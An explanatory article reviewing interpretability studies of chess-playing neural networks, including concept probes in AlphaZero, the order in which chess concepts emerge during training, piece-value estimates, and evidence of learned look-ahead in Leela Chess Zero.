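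McGrath and colleagues don't choose between the two readings. They think that on either one, these concepts are probably intermediate results that later blocks use but that don't feed directly into the policy or the value. This account fits imbalance well, since a probe cannot predict it from the last block and it has almost no weight in their approximation of the network's value as a sum of Stockfish concepts. The account fits material less well, because material matters a great deal in the same approximation. The late blocks may have merged Stockfish's measure of material into a broader judgment of who is winning. That measure also includes terms that depend on the position, which may be why the probe's score falls for it but rises for the plain difference in piece count.

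Some evidence suggests that the loss is not complete. McGrath and colleagues measured how individual activations vary with the input over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Some activations carry local features, such as which piece stands on a square, from the first block to the last. If the network does this across the whole board, the late blocks still contain the information needed to work out the material, but it is spread over too many activations for a sparse probe to recover. A more flexible probe might recover it, but might do so by counting the pieces itself.

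Probe accuracy for material imbalance falls in the later blocks only after about 100,000 training steps. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already argued from AlphaZero's games, in their 2019 book *Game Changer*, that AlphaZero evaluates material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8. The probe results are consistent with this, although a change in how the network encodes imbalance would produce the same results.

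McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run, which started from different random parameters, and regard the results as stable. The main patterns are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, both runs used the same network design and the same human positions, so a different design might place the concepts in different blocks. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers reports that the co-author Nenad Tomašev described the agreement between runs as "by no means absolute", citing differences in the course of training and the choice of openings.

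### The largest errors

The worst errors of a good probe can be informative too. If they came from random noise, they should occur in unrelated positions.

McGrath and colleagues tested how well a probe could predict Stockfish's total score from block 10 of the final checkpoint, where the probe is most accurate. They then examined the 0.05% of test positions with the highest squared error, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

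Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. White is nine points behind in material, and Stockfish's evaluation function gives White a very low score. A person would call the position roughly level because White is about to recapture, and the probe's prediction is closer to that judgment. The probe was fitted to reproduce Stockfish's score, so the mismatch suggests that the activations it uses already reflect the recapture.

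McGrath and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the two programs search. When Stockfish's search reaches an exchange of pieces, it continues until the captures are over and only then applies the evaluation function, so the function doesn't need to be accurate in the middle of an exchange. AlphaZero has no such extension. Its search can stop between two captures, and the network's value for that position then goes into the averages that guide the choice of move. If that value treated the queen as lost with nothing in return, it would mislead the search, so the network itself has to account for the recapture.

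McGrath and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They describe AlphaZero's simulations as running to a fixed depth, but the argument only requires that a simulation can end at any new position, including one in the middle of an exchange. The training target also gives a reason to expect this, because the value is trained on the final results of games, and a player who can take the queen back has usually not lost.

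The comparison positions may be scarce, because human players who lose a queen for nothing tend to resign. In a database of human games, a large share of the positions with a missing queen will therefore be halfway through an exchange. A penalized probe also tends to underestimate extreme scores. Testing the probe on positions in which White is a queen down and cannot recapture would distinguish this bias from a difference in look-ahead. If the probe predicted Stockfish's score well there, the case for a difference in look-ahead would be much stronger.

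### A search without predefined concepts

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that compresses a large table of numbers into a small set of recurring patterns. The method requires a table with no negative numbers, and AlphaZero's activations contain none because each block sets negative results to zero.

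After each block, every square of the board has 256 activations. The method approximates this list a as a sum of 36 fixed patterns, called factors:

a ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω₃₆f₃₆

Each factor f is a list of 256 numbers and is the same for all squares and positions. The weights ω differ from square to square and measure how strongly each factor is present there. Neither the factors nor the weights can contain negative numbers, so factors cannot cancel each other out. McGrath and colleagues fitted the factors for each block on 10,000 positions by minimizing the squared error of the approximation. To interpret a factor, they drew its 64 weights on the chessboard for 50 randomly chosen positions and looked for a rule that would explain the pattern.

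Several factors in the early blocks show possible moves. One in block 1 marks squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away and only towards the upper right. By block 3, another factor marks the opponent's diagonal moves in full. The range grows gradually because each convolution passes information only between neighboring squares. Connecting a bishop on a1 with its furthest target on h8 therefore takes at least seven convolutions. This limit also helps explain why the scores for threats rise over several blocks.

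The study of individual activations found that a few in block 1 respond to a bishop or a queen on a particular square, and others to a rook or a queen. The network has grouped pieces that share a way of moving. The input doesn't indicate this grouping, since it represents each type of piece on a separate board.

A second factor in block 3 counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square. Players make the same count to work out whether an exchange will win or lose material. In block 18, near the end of the network, one factor seems to mark good squares for the player to move to, though McGrath and colleagues put a question mark after this interpretation. In one example it highlights d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended.

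These are selected highlights from 720 factors, 36 for each of the 20 blocks. Most of the factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. The method may have used the wrong number of factors, or the activations for a square may no longer describe that square, so drawing them on a board would be misleading. Some factors may represent ideas too complex to recognize without first understanding the earlier blocks. Interpretations of even the readable factors rest on visual inspection. McGrath and colleagues say that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative tests, ideally by changing the input and observing how the factor responds.

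The unexplained factors are consistent with the probe scores leveling off after about block 10. The network has mostly finished computing the human concepts on the list by then, so its second half must be doing something else. It may be choosing between moves or computing properties of the position that are not on the list. Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author of the study, told Doggers he had the impression that AlphaZero finds certain patterns meaningful that "actually make little sense for humans".

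### A network trained on engine evaluations

Lomasov and colleagues found a stronger decline with depth in the grandmaster-level network that they also tested on Chess960. This network is an 18-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained it on positions from human games, with Stockfish's evaluations of the moves as targets, rather than by self-play. Human concepts in this network could therefore come from the human games or from Stockfish, so it is useful for comparing where concepts appear in a network, but not for testing whether self-play produces them.

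Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 for six concepts, using 1,500 positions that experts had labeled by theme. Their best method searched for a sparse weighted sum that is higher for positions with the concept than for those without it. On ordinary chess, its accuracy ranged from 77.2% for center control to 85.7% for pawn play in the center (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy was highest in layers 2 to 5 and had typically dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. It fell in the same way with the other two methods. The pawn themes were among the easiest to detect, unlike in AlphaZero, but the two studies defined their pawn concepts very differently.

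The early scores may have been higher because the network receives a candidate move along with the position, and the researchers used its activations for the move it had chosen. If that move advances the g-pawn, a probe might detect the theme "advancement of the f, g and h pawns" from the move alone. Early layers would then score well because they are still close to the input. AlphaZero's network receives no candidate move, so its probes could not rely on one.

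Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do, while the deeper layers, which drive the network's strong play, drift towards "alien" representations. The measurements support a narrower claim, that simple probes detect these six concepts less well in deeper layers. As in AlphaZero, the network may have discarded the information or changed its form. The contrast between human-like early layers and strong deep ones is also questionable, because the deep layers select moves using what the early layers have computed. The network's strong play may therefore depend on human-like concepts even if probes can no longer detect them just before it selects a move.

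## When chess concepts appear during training

McGrath and colleagues compared checkpoints of AlphaZero, from the initial random network to the final one after a million training steps, to find when chess concepts appeared. They fitted probes to the checkpoints, measured how closely AlphaZero's value estimates followed several of Stockfish's concepts, and recorded which opening moves the policy favored. Most of the changes they could date occurred in the first 13% of training.

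| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The policy treats all first moves about equally, and no concept predicts the value |
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to predict the value slightly |
| 10,000–30,000 | Material becomes a strong predictor of the value |
| 25,000–60,000 | The policy adopts standard openings |
| From 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain substantial weight, and many probe scores climb |
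| 128,000 | The relative values of the pieces settle near the textbook ones |

In the 2021 version of their study, McGrath and colleagues reported that material began to predict the value at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The 2022 version has confidence intervals from three training runs and also shows smaller effects. Material and space (the room a side has behind its pawns) have some weight from 2,000 steps, and the weights of the other three concepts rise slightly after 8,000. The order is the same in both versions.

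### Predicting the value from concepts

Because probes don't show whether a concept matters to the network's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's value from human concepts, using the formula

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

Here c₁ to c₆ are Stockfish's scores for material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats, the w's are their weights, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which is also the range of the value. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation, so a weight reflects the effect of a typical difference in that concept and one can compare the six. For each checkpoint they looked for the weights that minimize

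(1/N) · Σ |v̂ − v|

over 100,000 positions, where v is the network's own value. This average absolute error is called the L1 loss. It gives less influence to extreme cases than a squared error would. Suppose a player is a queen down but can force checkmate, so that the network's value is 0.95 while the formula predicts −0.85. The error of 1.8 counts as much as 18 errors of 0.1. With squared errors it would count as much as 324 of them, and a few such positions could distort the weights.

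At the start of training, no concept's weight differs reliably from zero. Material's weight then rises quickly and levels off. Doggers points out that it later declines, while subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety become more important. Imbalance has a small weight at 32,000 steps, but that weight soon falls back to almost zero.

A concept's weight can rise even if its importance relative to other concepts stays the same. An untrained network's value estimate has little to do with who is winning, so no concept can predict it. As the estimate becomes more decisive, the weights of all relevant concepts should grow. The later decline in the weight of material is more informative, because more decisive estimates alone would have raised that weight along with the others.

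Concepts also tend to occur together. For example, a player with more pieces usually has more mobility. Since the formula includes material, mobility's weight roughly measures what mobility adds beyond material. But the formula leaves out other concepts, such as passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). If these affect the network's evaluation, the weights of the six included concepts may reflect part of their effect.

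Each weight is also an average over very different positions. An exposed king is a serious problem while the queens are on the board, but in an endgame the king often belongs in the center. The weights don't show how the network distinguishes these cases, or how much of the value the six concepts explain together. They also don't show that changing king safety would change the value.

Even so, material could plausibly come first because of how AlphaZero is trained. It learns to evaluate positions from the results of its own games, and early in training both sides play almost at random. An extra queen helps even a player who has no plan, but a weakened king matters much less when the opponent doesn't know how to attack it. Material is therefore a useful predictor almost from the beginning, while king safety can become one only after the program has learned to attack. If this explanation is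 right, AlphaZero learns material first for much the same reason that human beginners do, but the weights alone can't confirm it.

### The values of the pieces

McGrath and colleagues fitted a second version of the formula whose only inputs were the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They used only positions where at least one of these numbers differed, and divided the resulting weights by the pawn's weight.

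Suppose the fit gives a pawn a weight of 0.15 and a knight 0.45, with b at zero. The knight is then worth three pawns, and a player ahead by a knight has a predicted value of tanh(0.45), or 0.42. If a queen has a weight of 1.35, being one queen ahead gives 0.87 and two ahead gives 0.99. The second queen adds little because the first has nearly decided the game.

AlphaZero's weights for each type of piece approach the commonly accepted values by about 128,000 training steps, long after material starts to predict the network's evaluation of a position. The network apparently learns early that having more pieces is better, but takes much longer to learn how much each type is worth.

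In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had already estimated piece values from the results of AlphaZero's games. They trained the program on ordinary chess and on nine variants with slightly different rules. For each, they generated 10,000 games at one second per move and fitted the same kind of formula to the final results, but with squared errors. Their estimates therefore measure what the pieces are worth in AlphaZero's play, rather than how its network evaluates them.

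| Source of the values (pawn = 1) | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual textbook values | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman's values (1999) | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, no castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

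For ordinary chess, the estimates are close to the human values, with the bishop slightly ahead of the knight, as most strong players would expect. In a variant where pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns, mostly because the pawn, which serves as the unit, has become stronger. The knight is still worth about a third of a queen (0.30, compared with 0.32 in ordinary chess). The variants had no body of human games from which to derive piece values, yet the estimates change as one would expect from the new rules. This is good evidence that the familiar values reflect the rules of chess rather than human convention.

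Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as a gold standard. AlphaZero's games are longer and less diverse than human games, and a piece's value depends on the position and the stage of the game. Both studies also used piece counts as inputs, so their formulas would produce five piece values for any program that tends to win when it has more pieces. Finding values close to the textbook ones is still informative, but it doesn't show that the network stores a fixed value for each piece.

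### Kramnik's reading of the games

Vladimir Kramnik compared checkpoints from one training run by studying their games. McGrath and colleagues gave him 100 games for each of three pairings before he had seen their other results.

| Pairing | Result for the later checkpoint | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | 100 wins | Material |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | King safety in imbalanced positions |
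| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses (as published, though these add up to only 80) | King safety and judging which attacks will work |

Kramnik found that AlphaZero had only a crude understanding of material at 16,000 steps. In complex positions it entered exchanges that lost pieces, and the later version, which had a solid understanding of material, won by capturing them.

The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks, including sacrifices that paid off only much later, and overestimated its own attacks. Kramnik also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every respect. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could sometimes accept a piece its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defend accurately and win with the extra material. He saw less difference between the last two versions in positional play (the slow improvement of pieces and pawns)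 and in endgames.

His account agrees well with the value regression, and he wrote it without knowing what the regression had found. But he was a co-author and the only reader, and the order he describes is the one in which people usually learn chess. A strong player might expect a beginner to lose pieces and an intermediate player to misjudge attacks, regardless of the statistics. The test would have been stronger with several readers who didn't know which checkpoint had played which side.

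Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactical skills before positional ones. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the checkpoints play from two sets of openings. According to Doggers, the tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, which tend to produce sharp attacks, and the positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined, which tend to produce slower games.

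They expressed the differences in strength as Elo gaps. A player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counted as half a win. The gap between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was 365 points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones, which correspond to expected scores of about 89% and 88%. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gaps were 152 and 123 points, or about 71% and 67%.

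In both comparisons, AlphaZero improved slightly more in the tactical openings, which fits Kramnik's impression. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial and say that establishing the order in which the skills develop would take further work. The differences are small, and chance alone typically shifts the score of a 100-game match by two or three percentage points. The type of opening is also only a rough stand-in for the type of skill, since a quiet opening can lead to a tactical blunder. Sharp openings produce fewer draws, so the same advantage in skill may lead to a larger Elo gap in them. If positional skill comes later, AlphaZero should at some later stage improve more in the positional openings, but neither comparison shows this.

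### The burst of opening knowledge

For roughly the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's policy gives all first moves similar probabilities. Over the next 30,000 or so, it adopts the two most popular first moves among people, 1. e4 and 1. d4, which move a White pawn to the e4 or d4 square.

Black's replies to 1. e4 change just as fast. Four of the twenty possible replies (c5, c6, e5 and e6) are standard in human play. An untrained policy gives them a combined probability of about 20%, which rises to 80% by 60,000 steps. After 1. e4 e5, the policy quickly starts to favor both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then drops 2. d4 almost as quickly, leaving 2. Nf3, the usual human choice.

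McGrath and colleagues interpret these results as a natural sequence in which the network learns piece values, then acquires basic opening knowledge in a short burst, and then refines its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps. They suggest that by the time of the burst, the network may have the concepts it needs to recognize a good opening. Mobility is an obvious candidate, because 1. e4 and 1. d4 open lines for the bishops and the queen, and mobility gains weight in the network's evaluation of positions over the same period.

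The timing supports this suggestion but doesn't prove it. Good and bad first moves lead to positions that differ only slightly, so the search can't distinguish them until the value estimate is accurate enough. Any improvement that made it accurate enough could cause a sudden change in the openings, whether or not that improvement involved mobility. The piece values are also still changing when the burst occurs, so the first two stages overlap.

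### Comparison with human history

People arrived at their opening moves by a different route. McGrath and colleagues compared the two histories using entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

White has twenty possible first moves, sixteen with pawns and four with knights. If each has a probability of 1/20, the entropy is H = −20 × (1/20) × log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero starts training at this value. After a million steps, its three runs ended at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, an average of 2.86.

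In recorded human games, by contrast, the first move became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, its entropy was 0.33 bits, about what it would be if 94% of games began with 1. e4 and the rest with one other move. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, as 1. d4, 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 became more popular.

An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally likely moves, and Tomašev and colleagues use an equivalent conversion to count the moves worth considering. By this measure, AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first moves from 20 to about seven, while people widened theirs from just over one to nearly four.

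The opposite trends in entropy are less significant than they appear. A network with random parameters starts near maximum entropy, so learning to prefer any move lowers it. The human records start with players who already had firm ideas about the opening. McGrath and colleagues note that the historical games come mostly from relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner. The human figure also combines the choices of many players, while AlphaZero's describes a single policy.

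AlphaZero's final figure probably overstates how many first moves it rates as good. Its policy learns from short searches with added noise, which visit some moves that a longer search would reject. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues advise against reading much into the strong preference for 1. d4 that develops late in training.

### Different runs, different openings

Nenad Tomašev, a co-author of both AlphaZero studies, told Doggers that he wanted to know whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started over. Researchers can retrain AlphaZero as a substitute for rerunning human history, and he called the program a "Petri dish" for this question.

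The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. For many years, players considered 3… a6 the best reply and 3… Nf6, the Berlin Defense, slightly worse. Kramnik used the Berlin successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Kasparov. In the study by Tomašev and colleagues, he recalls that chess engines of the 1990s put White about a pawn ahead in the endgame that often results. Many players now consider the two replies equally good.

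McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times with the same settings and different random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's starting parameters and other chance events. After a million steps, the four policies gave these probabilities:

| Training run | 3… a6 | 3… Nf6 (Berlin) | 3… Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
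| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on each of the main defenses, and every run had a strong preference. This is surprising if the replies are about equally good, because a policy could then divide its probability between them. A likely explanation is that the training loop can reinforce early preferences, just as it can reinforce errors. A reply that happens to do slightly better at first can become strongly preferred if later results don't correct the preference.

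This also shows that a single run can be misleading. Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin in their one run on ordinary chess, and noted that this matched the human view of the Berlin endgame as solid. With another seed, they might have found that AlphaZero agreed with the older human preference for 3… a6.

The concepts seem more stable than the openings. The value regression has confidence intervals across three runs, and its weights grow in a clear order despite the variation between runs. This makes sense if an extra rook helps win whichever defense Black prefers. But three or four runs can't reliably reveal an unusual order that occurs, say, once in twenty.

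### How far the timeline carries over

McGrath and colleagues caution that their results may depend on the training configuration. The step counts certainly do, because the number of positions in each training step varies between programs. AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step, so it had processed about 131 million by step 32,000. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a much smaller program that learned from random parameters in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. It uses 2,048 positions per step and would need 64,000 steps to process as many.

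The two runs would still not be comparable if they used the same number of examples. Braun increases the search from 300 to 800 visits per move as training proceeds, passes a new network to self-play every 500 steps instead of every 1,000, and starts about half of the games from interesting positions in earlier games. These choices affect the data the network has trained on by a given step. A statement such as "king safety appears at 32,000 steps" therefore applies only to AlphaZero with these settings. The order in which concepts appear is more likely to hold in other runs, but this also needs testing.

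No published study appears to have repeated the timeline on another self-taught chess program, although Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modeled on AlphaZero, would be a natural choice. Among recent studies, the one by Jiao and colleagues follows the original method most closely. They kept the parameters of Maia-2 fixed and compared its settings for weaker and stronger human players, so their results don't show the order in which a program learns concepts.

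*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another chess network, which had to learn which moves are legal. It first learned to move its own side's pieces, then to find one legal move, and finally to identify all the legal moves in a position. Most of this change came early in training. AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves from the start, so its learning begins after this stage.

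The closest comparison comes from Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) looked for nine concepts that people teach to Hex players in 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style program. One is the bridge, a pair of stones that their owner can always connect, because if the opponent blocks one of the two cells linking them, the other is still free.

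Researchers studying Hex found that simple and complex concepts developed in parallel, with no obvious curriculum. The network learned which cells are neighbors at about the same time as the concepts that depend on this. This differs from the sequence in chess, possibly because most of the Hex concepts are patterns for connecting stones and so may be useful at the same stage of training, while material and king safety have much less in common. Go networks trained by self-play can also learn concepts in a different order from humans. They learn ladders late, although human beginners learn them early.

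The Hex study also compared the network with the full program, which includes search. The program began to play the right moves in test positions before probes showed any improvement in the network. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the concepts seem to emerge first in the search, and that the network picks them up as it is trained to predict the search's choices. If chess works the same way, the probes and the value regression date each concept somewhat late. Kramnik studied games played with search, so he could have seen signs of a concept before probes could detect it in the network. But his three pairings, each separated by a doubling of the training time, are too far apart to reveal such a delay.

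## Whether the networks use these concepts to choose moves

McGrath and colleagues used probes to find information about many human concepts in AlphaZero's activations, but the network may not use this information to choose a move. Each residual block only adds a correction to its input, so information can reach the late blocks even if no calculation there depends on it. The information can also be a by-product of a calculation that serves another purpose.

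To test whether a network uses a concept to choose moves, researchers alter its activations, let the remaining layers finish the calculation and check whether the move changes. A probe alone can't show this, because it can predict a concept from activations that don't affect the move. Suppose one activation, a, is 1 when the king is exposed, and another, b, is 1 when an enemy queen stands near the king. The two agree in most games, so a probe can predict king exposure from either. If the policy's score for a defensive move is 2b, changing b from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 2, but changing a has no effect.

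If overwriting certain activations makes a good move much less likely, the network was relying on them. If the network plays better when a concept is strengthened, its later layers can respond to that concept, though they may not do so in ordinary play.

### Strengthening concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues strengthened concepts in AlphaZero. They represented each concept by a vector v, a list of weights fitted so that the weighted sum of the activations is higher in positions that show the concept than in positions that don't. Such a vector works like a probe, but it also gives a direction in which to push the activations. In its simplest form, the push is

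z′ = z + α · v

where z is the list of activations, z′ is the altered list and α sets the strength. If z is (2, 1, 0), v is (0, 1, 1) and α is 0.5, the altered activations are (2, 1.5, 0.5). The weighted sum rises from 1 to 2, as if the position showed more of the concept, and the first activation stays the same.

Schut and colleagues pushed the network's activations along the vector for a strategic theme and checked whether the network solved more chess puzzles on that theme. The puzzles came from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each theme. Vectors that fitted their concept better also improved puzzle solving more. An arbitrary disturbance of the network should not produce this relationship, so the vectors seem to capture something that the later layers can use.

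The test is weaker evidence about ordinary play. The solution to every puzzle in a theme is a move of that type, so an intervention that makes the network more likely to choose such moves will tend to raise the score even if the network normally makes little use of the concept. Finding out what the network relies on requires removing information.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero's search explicitly works out what happens after the opponent accepts a sacrifice, but the probe scores for mate threats could not show whether the network also does some of this. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this by intervening on a network from Leela Chess Zero. They switched off the search, so every move came from the policy alone.

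The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It learned from self-play games and their search results, without human games. An earlier Leela network guided that search, so this one learned from a predecessor's play, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own. Its input also includes a table showing, for each square, which other squares some chess piece could reach in one move.

Leela normally receives the current position and the seven before it, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to use only the current one. Cruz (2025) used the same version in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and explains that the fine-tuning makes altered positions simpler to construct and does not reduce performance.

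In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The transformer keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each square, so they could test whether the activations for h4 affect the choice of the knight move.

They used a technique called activation patching:

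1. Make a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece. In the example, the change is on h6. Keep only changes that strongly affect Leela's preferred move but barely affect a weaker Leela network, because these are more likely to involve look-ahead than simple rules of thumb.
2. Run the network on the changed position and store its activations.
3. Run the network on the original position, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with the stored ones.
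4. Let the later layers finish, and measure how much less likely the correct move has become.

The replacement activations come from a real position, so they are less likely than artificial ones to make the network's output meaningless. Mixing activations from two positions is still artificial, though, so the comparison with other squares is essential.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the activations for the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the square with the changed piece and the first move's target square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, the important square is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers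 and g6 in the late ones.

A large drop in log odds doesn't always change the move. If the correct move starts with a probability of 90%, a drop of 1.88 leaves it at 58%, and the network still plays it. The experiment therefore shows that the choice depends on information about the future square, but not how often the network would have played something else.

The next experiment traced how that information reaches the first move. In a transformer, components called attention heads let each square collect information from the others, with a weight for each of the 64 × 64 pairs of squares. One head in layer 12 often has a large weight for passing information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough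 to reduce a probability of 50% to about 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the way a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues inspected the weights and identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360 in the network. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after the third move. To test this in the example, they would stop the rook heads from passing on information from h4, so that the network could not detect the check from there. On puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the right piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The input table probably helped the network develop these heads, but the table doesn't distinguish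 one type of piece from another.

Finally, Jenner and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict the third move's target square. For every square y, the probe computes

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

where h(y) is the list of activations for that square, h(t) is the list for the first move's target square, and U, V and c are fitted. The square with the highest score is the prediction. It was correct in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

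Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses information about the move it would play after its next one. The evidence is less clear for the opponent's reply in between, because the squares involved in that reply were not comparably important. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of the puzzles. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, as a search algorithm does.

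The puzzles are far from typical positions. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, so look-ahead may play a smaller part in quiet positions, or different heads may carry it out.

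In a network trained on human games, the location of a calculation can vary with the skill level being imitated. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, which imitates human players of a given rating. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured the effect on the score of a particular move. For knight forks of king and queen, the average depth of the important heads increased by 0.88 layers when he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, although the network's parameters stayed fixed. Maia-3 could have learned forks from the human games, so this result is not evidence about what self-play produces. But it is a reason not to assume that a head identified in one set of conditions has the same function in others.

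### Solutions that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong and found that it had often reached the right move in an earlier layer.

Sandmann and colleagues used an extension of the logit lens, a method for reading a network's output before the calculation is complete. It sets the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and passes the result through the policy head, which gives a probability for every move. They then had these intermediate policies play one another. The policy after layer 11 was rated 1,117 and the complete network 2,268, so most of the improvement comes in the last three layers.

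Some correct solutions disappear in those same layers. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, Black can win by sacrificing a rook on g4:

| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 (wins) | 71.7% | 73.3% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
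| Rook to f1 (about equal) | 0.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 (about equal) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

The value output is also wrong about the puzzle at first. It gives Black a 4.5% chance of winning before the sacrifice, but 97.9% once the rook has taken on g4. Across the forgotten puzzles, the network rates the position after the correct move above the position after its own choice in 97% of cases. A search one move deep would therefore correct most of these mistakes.

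To test whether look-ahead fails in forgotten puzzles and the intermediate layers find the right move by luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 of these puzzles. The results were similar. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe could predict it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the single attention weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

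They also checked whether this cut changes the preferred move, using forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. The cut displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. In those puzzles, the intermediate solution depended on information about the later move. In the others, different heads may have carried the same information, or simpler cues such as an available check may have been enough. So look-ahead is present in forgotten puzzles in general, but it may not have produced every solution that the network then dropped.

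### A preference for safe moves

In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Among the 8,648 puzzles selected for the look-ahead tests, most of the correct moves are checks or captures, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favor safe moves.

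To test this, they measured which human concepts each layer's preferred moves tend to improve. As in the AlphaZero probes, the concepts are sub-scores from Stockfish 8. For a concept c, the preference of a layer is

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(after m) − c(before))

where π(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. The sum over all legal moves is the average change in the concept if one picks moves with these probabilities.

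Suppose there are only two moves. A sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and raises the player's threats by 60. A quiet move raises king safety by 10 and leaves threats unchanged. A layer that gives the sacrifice a 70% probability has a preference of −11 for king safety and 42 for threats. If the final policy gives the sacrifice a 20% probability, the preferences become 4 and 12.

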